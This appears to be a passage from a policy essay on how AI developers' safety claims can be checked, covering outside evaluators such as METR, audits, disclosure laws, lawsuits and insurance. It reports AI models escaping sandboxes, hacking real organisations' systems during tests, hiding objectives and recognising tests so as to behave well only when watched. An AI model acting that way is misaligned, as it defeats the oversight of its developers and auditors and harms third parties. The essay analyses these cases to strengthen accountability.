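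METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best indication so far of what such access can achieve, although most of the work took place before the October announcement. The assessment lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models, but it did learn when most employees had begun using each internal model, which outsiders rarely find out.

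Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The published part of the evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. An index of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

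METR based its judgement partly on evidence that readers can't see. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to indicate where a redaction mattered, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Customers who could not judge Anthropic's claims now have to trust METR's, so the assessment is a credence good too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should demand the full version from Anthropic. That would at least let Congress see the evidence METR relied on.

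Preparing records for an outside evaluator also led Anthropic to an incident that its own search had missed. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff discovered a set that the scan had left out. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

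Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. The October terms, announced a month later, partly address the complaint about authority by giving up the veto. But Anthropic can still end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR refuses payment, which removes one motive for leniency, but it still has another because it needs that access to do its work.

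Financial independence is a more obvious problem with a second partner, the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who depend on Anthropic financially, and a joint programme of this size could create such dependence. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

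### Audits against a published standard

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI argues that AI companies should not be allowed to "grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) puts it. It campaigns for full audits, which standards groups such as Guidelight have also proposed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would have deep and secure access to private information and would examine the whole organisation, including how it uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety.

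*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at the highest they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. In a conversation for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) compare the highest level to treaty verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next level up for the most advanced developers.

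A common scale would let customers compare developers on safety, as crash ratings let them compare cars. METR's reviews don't support such comparisons because each examines a different claim with different evidence. But a common standard can measure the wrong thing, as when Responsible Care's auditors certified management systems and ignored emissions.

Developers would also need a reason to accept an audit. According to The Decoder, Brundage thinks business customers and insurers could require audits even if governments did not. If a customer refused to buy from unaudited developers, R would depend on passing an audit. So far companies have made a vaguer pledge, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence signed in 2026, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

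### Compared with Gujarat and Bangladesh

In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful when plants no longer chose or paid them and engineers repeated some of their measurements. In Bangladesh, the Accord published its inspections and cut off factories that refused to make repairs. The table compares checks on AI developers with those arrangements:

| | Government tests | METR's reviews | Embedded evaluators | Proposed audits |
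|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker sees | A nearly finished model | The company's report and some private evidence | Internal data, training and staff | The whole organisation |
| Time | A short period before release | About nine weeks for the February report | Continuous | Limited at the lowest level, continuous at the highest |
| Who chooses the checker | The government, if the company agrees to a test | The company | The company | Depends on the rules adopted |
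| Who pays | Taxpayers | METR, apart from free use of models | METR for its own team, not settled in general | Depends on the rules adopted |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Not routinely | No | No | Depends on the rules adopted |
| Publication | Often only a summary | Yes, but the company could veto it | Yes, but the company can redact it | Depends on the rules adopted |
| Automatic penalty for a bad result | None | None | None | Only if customers, insurers or the law impose one |

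Government testing comes closest to the Gujarat model in how evaluators are paid, and METR achieves something similar by refusing fees. No existing check has penalties like the Accord's. Anthropic has chosen its own reviewers so far. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reports that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so.

Better access therefore raises the chance of detection (p) but leaves the penalty (F) close to zero, unless customers or the public react to what the evaluators find. The Gujarat plants that expected only a warning letter mostly kept polluting after the audits improved.

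### What an auditor can measure

An auditor can usually confirm that a developer followed a procedure, but confirming that the resulting model is safe is much harder. An engineer in Bangladesh could test whether a fire door closed, and an engineer in Gujarat could measure the soot from a chimney. No equivalent test exists for whether a model will behave well in new situations. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were no longer hard enough to settle the question, so the company asked 16 people instead.

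Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 sensitive tasks. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

0.999ⁿ

A model that fails one time in 1,000 on average has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, so a clean record would be good evidence that the model fails less often than that. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative, and the chance of a clean record rises to 74%. In both cases, an auditor could truthfully certify that the company ran 3,000 tests and saw no failures.

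Brundage calls this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but a model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer can present misleading results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says one limitation of its safety case is the possibility that the company's models notice tests more often than the company believes. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about whether people can keep control of AI systems.

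Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Confidence in a model's behaviour will depend on better measurement methods, which researchers are still developing.

Checking procedures is still useful. An evaluator with access to computing records and staff can often establish whether a company stopped training for six weeks, kept its monitoring switched on or searched every transcript. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement to slow down. They could check whether a company had stopped training even if they had not agreed on how to measure the safety of its models.

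### Secrecy, security and delay

Developers object that auditors would see trade secrets. Anthropic defended its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and its co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The motive for secrecy is partly commercial, but there is also a safety argument for it. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up would add to the danger.

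*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many details are legitimately confidential, and treats this as a reason to let qualified auditors see what the public can't. This answers the confidentiality objection to access, but readers still have to rely on the auditor. A second auditor could repeat part of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, under the same confidentiality rules so that nothing is revealed to competitors. Requiring auditors to state which conclusions rest on redacted evidence, as METR does, also makes it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

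Giving more people access also increases the risk that a model or a secret will leak. To limit this risk, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators who work on a developer's own equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, also have less need to take sensitive data elsewhere. These measures reduce the risk but can't eliminate it. A company's own employees pose the same risk, and there are many more of them.

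Delay is the hardest objection to answer, because a developer that waits for an audit may lose sales to one that doesn't. Embedded evaluators can do much of their work while a model is still in training, which shortens the wait. Opus 4.6 was already on sale when METR reviewed the February report, so the review caused no delay but also could not have kept a dangerous model off the market. An audit can do that only if the developer has to wait for the result. A developer would lose fewer sales by waiting if its competitors had to wait too.

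## Laws, lawsuits and insurance: the price of a false safety claim

Evaluators can expose a false safety claim, but this does little to deter companies that lose nothing when they are caught. Legislators, courts and shareholders can raise the penalty, which is F in the honesty condition p(R + F) ≥ C. Insurers can reduce C, the cost of the safety work, by charging careful companies less.

### Three disclosure laws

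California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a much weaker amended version in March 2026. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the Californian law, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the AI Act itself:

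| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | All providers of general-purpose models; the safety duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of the training data |
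| What they tell the government | Risk summaries every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Risk summaries every three months; critical incidents within 72 hours | Technical documents on request; serious incidents without undue delay |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Not in the Act, but a voluntary code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
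| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on catastrophic risks | No special protection | A separate directive protects employees and contractors |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; only the attorney general can sue for the fine | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force; the European Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |

Illinois has also enacted a law of this type, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

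Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summarised the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company that fears a fine can therefore promise less instead of making its systems safer. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The law would not have stopped it from doing so, though Anthropic gave reasons other than the risk of a fine.

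Both American laws were weakened before they took effect. The original version of New York's law required a yearly independent audit, banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million. In California, amendments cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an Assembly committee analysis.

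Employees may know that a published safety claim is false long before an outsider could find out. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish covered employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a falsified test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility in this way.

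### An attack that nobody had to report

California's SB 53 seemed designed for events like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

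KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models were taking an internal hacking test, and treats the law's exclusion for tests as decisive. That is debatable, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. But even if the exclusion didn't apply, nobody died, and the attack would still have had to meet the law's other conditions.

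Customers would not have learned much from a report anyway. The state keeps incident reports confidential, and its first annual summary, due in January 2027, will leave out the companies' names. Customers therefore cannot punish a company for an incident that only the state knows about. The reports may still help legislators write better laws, which is much of their purpose. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks while trusting companies to design their own precautions, and argues that California needs stronger outside assessment and fuller reports of serious incidents.

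Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it a month after the attack. A company that has already disclosed an embarrassing incident has a commercial reason to want its rivals to disclose theirs. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly admitted to a model escaping containment. KQED notes that the other developers' silence doesn't mean they had no such incidents.

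### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, it took in the equivalent of New York's $3 million fine in 24 minutes. The European maximum is 3% of the previous year's revenue, or 11 days' worth.

Suppose a developer saves $50 million by skipping safety work it claims to have done. If exposure costs it the fine but no customers, the honesty condition gives these results:

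| Law | Largest fine | Chance of detection needed to deter the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act, revenue of $9 billion | $270 million | 19% |
| EU AI Act, revenue of $67 billion | $2 billion | 2.5% |

The two European rows use Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 and in the third quarter of 2026. The fine is based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind the current revenue of a company growing this fast.

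The American fines add little deterrence even if customers do react. If exposure would also cost the developer $100 million in business, a $1 million fine lowers the detection rate above which honesty is more profitable only from 50% to 49.5%. A court could find many violations at once, but it would have to find 50 and impose the maximum fine for each before the fines alone matched what the company had saved.

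The European law also penalizes a provider that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information, with the same 3% fine at risk. However, most leading developers signed a code of practice in 2025 that requires them to send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office but to publish only summaries, and only in some cases. European officials may therefore learn which developers are careful without customers finding out. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act's requirements apply to both.

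### Suing over a promise

States can also use older laws that ban deceiving consumers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices (Florida Attorney General's complaint), and eight more attorneys general sued in October. The states say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

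PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes two of the statements at issue. OpenAI's website describes safety as "core to our mission", and a LinkedIn advertisement told parents that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT. The advertisement's claim is much easier to disprove, because an investigator could open an account as a 14-year-old and look for a time when the protections were off. No test could show that safety isn't core to a company's mission, and a company that harms people may still believe that it is.

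American courts call vague praise "puffery" and generally refuse to treat it as deception, on the theory that no reasonable buyer relies on it. This gives companies a reason to make their safety claims vaguer. A specific claim tells buyers more but is easier to sue over, so a cautious lawyer may advise replacing it with a statement about the company's values.

An ambiguous rule offers similar protection. In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode read the relevant documents and found no ambiguity. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so if a rule has two plausible meanings, a company can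 defend itself by citing the one it satisfied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Regulators have had more success against specific claims, though the penalties have mostly been small. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Two cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later that year concerned safety more directly. IntelliVision had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias, and Evolv had overstated how well its scanners found weapons. IntelliVision had to stop making unsupported claims, and Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts, but neither paid a fine.

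American advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that the company lacked evidence, without proving the claim false. This is useful for a credence good such as AI safety, where buyers cannot check the claim, because it puts the burden of proof on the only party that could have done the tests.

### California's complaint

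On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, even as it ignored or missed signs that the models had already escaped. A court can check such claims against logs and emails. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

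The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a company can commit a violation each time it makes a misleading statement to a consumer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. A widely advertised AI safety claim could produce far more violations than a breach of SB 53. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, which would take away part of R.

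The investigation has also raised p. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted summaries. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports that an FTC probe into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

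Bonta's suit may discourage developers from disclosing incidents, because OpenAI's public disclosure of the attack helped make it a target. If developers conclude that they can avoid lawsuits by staying silent, they will disclose less. Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem, because a company that stayed silent would then be breaking the law too.

### What shareholders can sue for

Investors have a stronger claim than consumers if a company's prospectus is false. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue over a materially untrue statement or a misleading omission without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

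Suppose an investor bought Anthropic shares at the $83 offer price, and the price fell to $63 after someone exposed a false safety claim in the prospectus. The investor could claim $20 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause. If Anthropic proved that a slump in all AI shares caused $12 of the fall, the investor would receive $8 a share. For the roughly 1.1 billion shares in the offering, that would come to about $9 billion, or 9,000 times SB 53's largest fine.

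The damages would be smaller in practice, since many of the first buyers have sold. Section 11 also caps the purchase price used to calculate losses at the offer price, so nobody had a loss to claim when the shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November.

The threat of investor lawsuits mainly rewards developers for disclosing dangers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, so investors could hardly accuse it of concealing that. A careless developer that listed all its failings would be just as well protected. Victims outside the company get nothing from such a suit, and the company pays the damages with its current shareholders' money.

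Vagueness helps defendants here too. The bank Goldman Sachs told investors that "our clients' interests always come first", and shareholders sued in 2010 after regulators accused it of misleading clients. In 2023 an appeal court refused to let them sue as a group, partly because such generic statements had probably not affected the share price. Massey Energy, by contrast, gave investors figures for its accident rate. After an explosion in its Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders alleged that the figures had been false, and Massey's new owner paid $265 million to settle. AI developers have no standard figure equivalent to the accident rate that mines report.

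### Paying for the harm itself

A company that has to pay for the damage it causes loses money by being careless, even if it never makes a safety claim. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use a mathematical model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* to study whether the developer or the user should pay when AI gives bad advice. For example, a doctor asks an AI system whether surgery is safe. With probability ρ, the system is reliable and answers correctly. Otherwise it hallucinates and is right half the time by luck. Overall it is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, or 90% if ρ is 0.8. The doctor can check for hallucinations at a cost, and the developer can spend money to raise ρ.

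De Chiara and colleagues model a developer that sells an AI to a doctor. The doctor cannot see how much the developer has spent on reliability, so the developer cannot charge more for spending more, and only liability gives it a reason to invest. But a doctor who knows the developer will pay for mistakes has less reason to check the AI's answers, and may use the AI partly to shift the blame. They conclude that the user should be liable only when human checking is essential. Once the AI is accurate enough to work without it, making the developer liable improves reliability further.

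The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI, sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was negligent. The EU withdrew a broader proposal on AI liability, so liability for harms the directive leaves out remains uncertain.

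A company can also accept liability voluntarily, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues point out that such a promise can commit a company to investing more in avoiding infringement. The promise works like Akerlof's guarantee because it costs a seller more if the product is bad.

### How a premium can reward care

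Liability creates a demand for insurance, and an insurer loses money if it mistakes a careless company for a careful one. Suppose two companies sell AI agents that handle refunds for shops. The careless company has a 5% chance each year of causing a $20 million claim, and the careful one has a 1% chance. Their expected claims are $1 million and $200,000. If the insurer adds 25% for its costs and profit, the premiums are:

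| | Expected claims | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Careless company | $1 million | $1.25 million |
| Careful company | $200,000 | $250,000 |

Taking care saves a company $1 million a year in premiums, so it would be willing to spend up to that much a year on care. The company gets the discount every year, but it might face a lawsuit only once in a decade or never.

If the insurer can't tell the companies apart, it has to charge both about $750,000. The careful company then pays three times what its risk justifies and may cancel its policy. If it does, the insurer is left with only the careless one, as in Akerlof's market for lemons. The insurer would therefore benefit from spending $50,000 to inspect each applicant. This financial reason to inspect is an advantage insurers have over auditors who get paid whether or not they are right.

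The saving also depends on how much the law lets victims recover. If they could recover only a quarter of their losses, the difference in premiums would fall to $250,000, and an $800,000 safety programme would no longer pay for itself. Insurers base premiums on the harm their customers are legally liable for, so insurance gives companies little reason to protect people who have no legal claim.

Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Insurers limit this by making customers bear part of each loss and by checking their precautions. Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers do this. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), describe insurers as effective private regulators, while Abraham and Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), argue that insurers often put little effort into reducing their customers'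 risks. An insurer that pays for safety research also shares the benefit with competitors that copy the resulting rules.

### Exclusions and certificates

Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026 and let insurers stop covering harm from generative AI under ordinary business liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. WR Berkley's exclusion applied to practically any use of AI.

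An exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, so companies can't earn a discount by being careful. But it leaves businesses exposed to losses they may have thought somebody else would pay, which could lead them to demand evidence of safety or a guarantee from their AI supplier. It also gives specialist insurers a chance to sell the excluded coverage.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, combines a standard, an audit and insurance. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors examine a company's controls, and testers attack the agent at least every three months to keep the certificate up to date. A company that passes can use the certificate to get insurance. The voice company ElevenLabs insured its AI agents this way in early 2026.

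Under this arrangement, someone connected with the certificate pays if it proves wrong. That avoids one weakness of the certificate that the Karachi garment factory received three weeks before its fire. The startup still earns more by certifying more companies, so its incentive to certify carefully depends on how much of any loss it bears and how much the larger insurers behind it bear. AIUC-1 also certifies particular agents, often built by companies that rent a model from a frontier developer. A customer-service agent could pass every test while that developer neglected the security of its most dangerous unreleased model.

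In *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), Tomei, Jain and Franklin propose combining insurance with pressure from audits, buyers' purchasing rules and investors' due diligence. They argue that AI risk should become a financial risk that affects premiums, contracts and the cost of capital, and that standard disclosures would let insurers and investors compare companies. The four could reinforce each other, for example if a bank bought only from insured suppliers and the insurer accepted only audited ones. Much of the proposal depends on governments requiring the disclosures.

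### Where private insurance stops

Insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and they have no such record for AI catastrophes. ChatGPT has been public for four years without a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, that is consistent with any annual probability from zero to about 50%, even if the risk stayed constant. Newer models are also much more capable than those of 2022, so the past four years are weak evidence about next year's risk.

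Many policyholders may also suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than two years out of 1,000, so modest reserves are enough. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the 1% risk is a fault that hits them all at once. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year on average, but it now has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

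The largest disasters could cause more damage than a developer or its insurer could pay for. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another source said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. A developer and its shareholders have no financial reason to care about damage beyond what the developer could pay, and its insurer has none beyond the policy limit.

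Nuclear power offers one model for covering larger losses. Under the American Price-Anderson Act, operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each nuclear site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Each operator has money at stake in the safety of the others, which may help explain why the industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island worked better than Responsible Care. A similar pool for frontier developers would give them a reason to inspect one another. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, and $16 billion would fall far short of covering the worst cases. The act also limits the operators' total liability, which critics regard as a subsidy.

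*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay fees based on experts' estimates of how likely each one is to cause a disaster. A developer with a 0.1% annual chance of causing $5 trillion of damage would pay $5 billion a year, and halving the risk would save it $2.5 billion. The fees would fund safety research. A scheme like this could charge developers in advance for catastrophes that no court could deal with afterwards. Its weakness is that experts disagree enormously about the risk. If one put the chance at 0.001% and another at 1%, the fee could be $50 million or $50 billion, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby for the lower figure.

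In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) instead proposes making companies pay heavily for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose 1,000 near misses are likely for every catastrophe of the same kind costing $5 trillion. If a court charged the developer $5 billion for each near miss, on top of the actual damage, the developer would face the full expected cost of the catastrophe while it still had the money to pay. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

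The attack on Hugging Face might have been such a case, but a jury would have had to decide how close it came to something worse. American courts also rarely allow punitive damages above nine times the actual loss, so legislators would probably have to change the law. If admitting a near miss could cost billions, developers would also have a much stronger reason to hide one.
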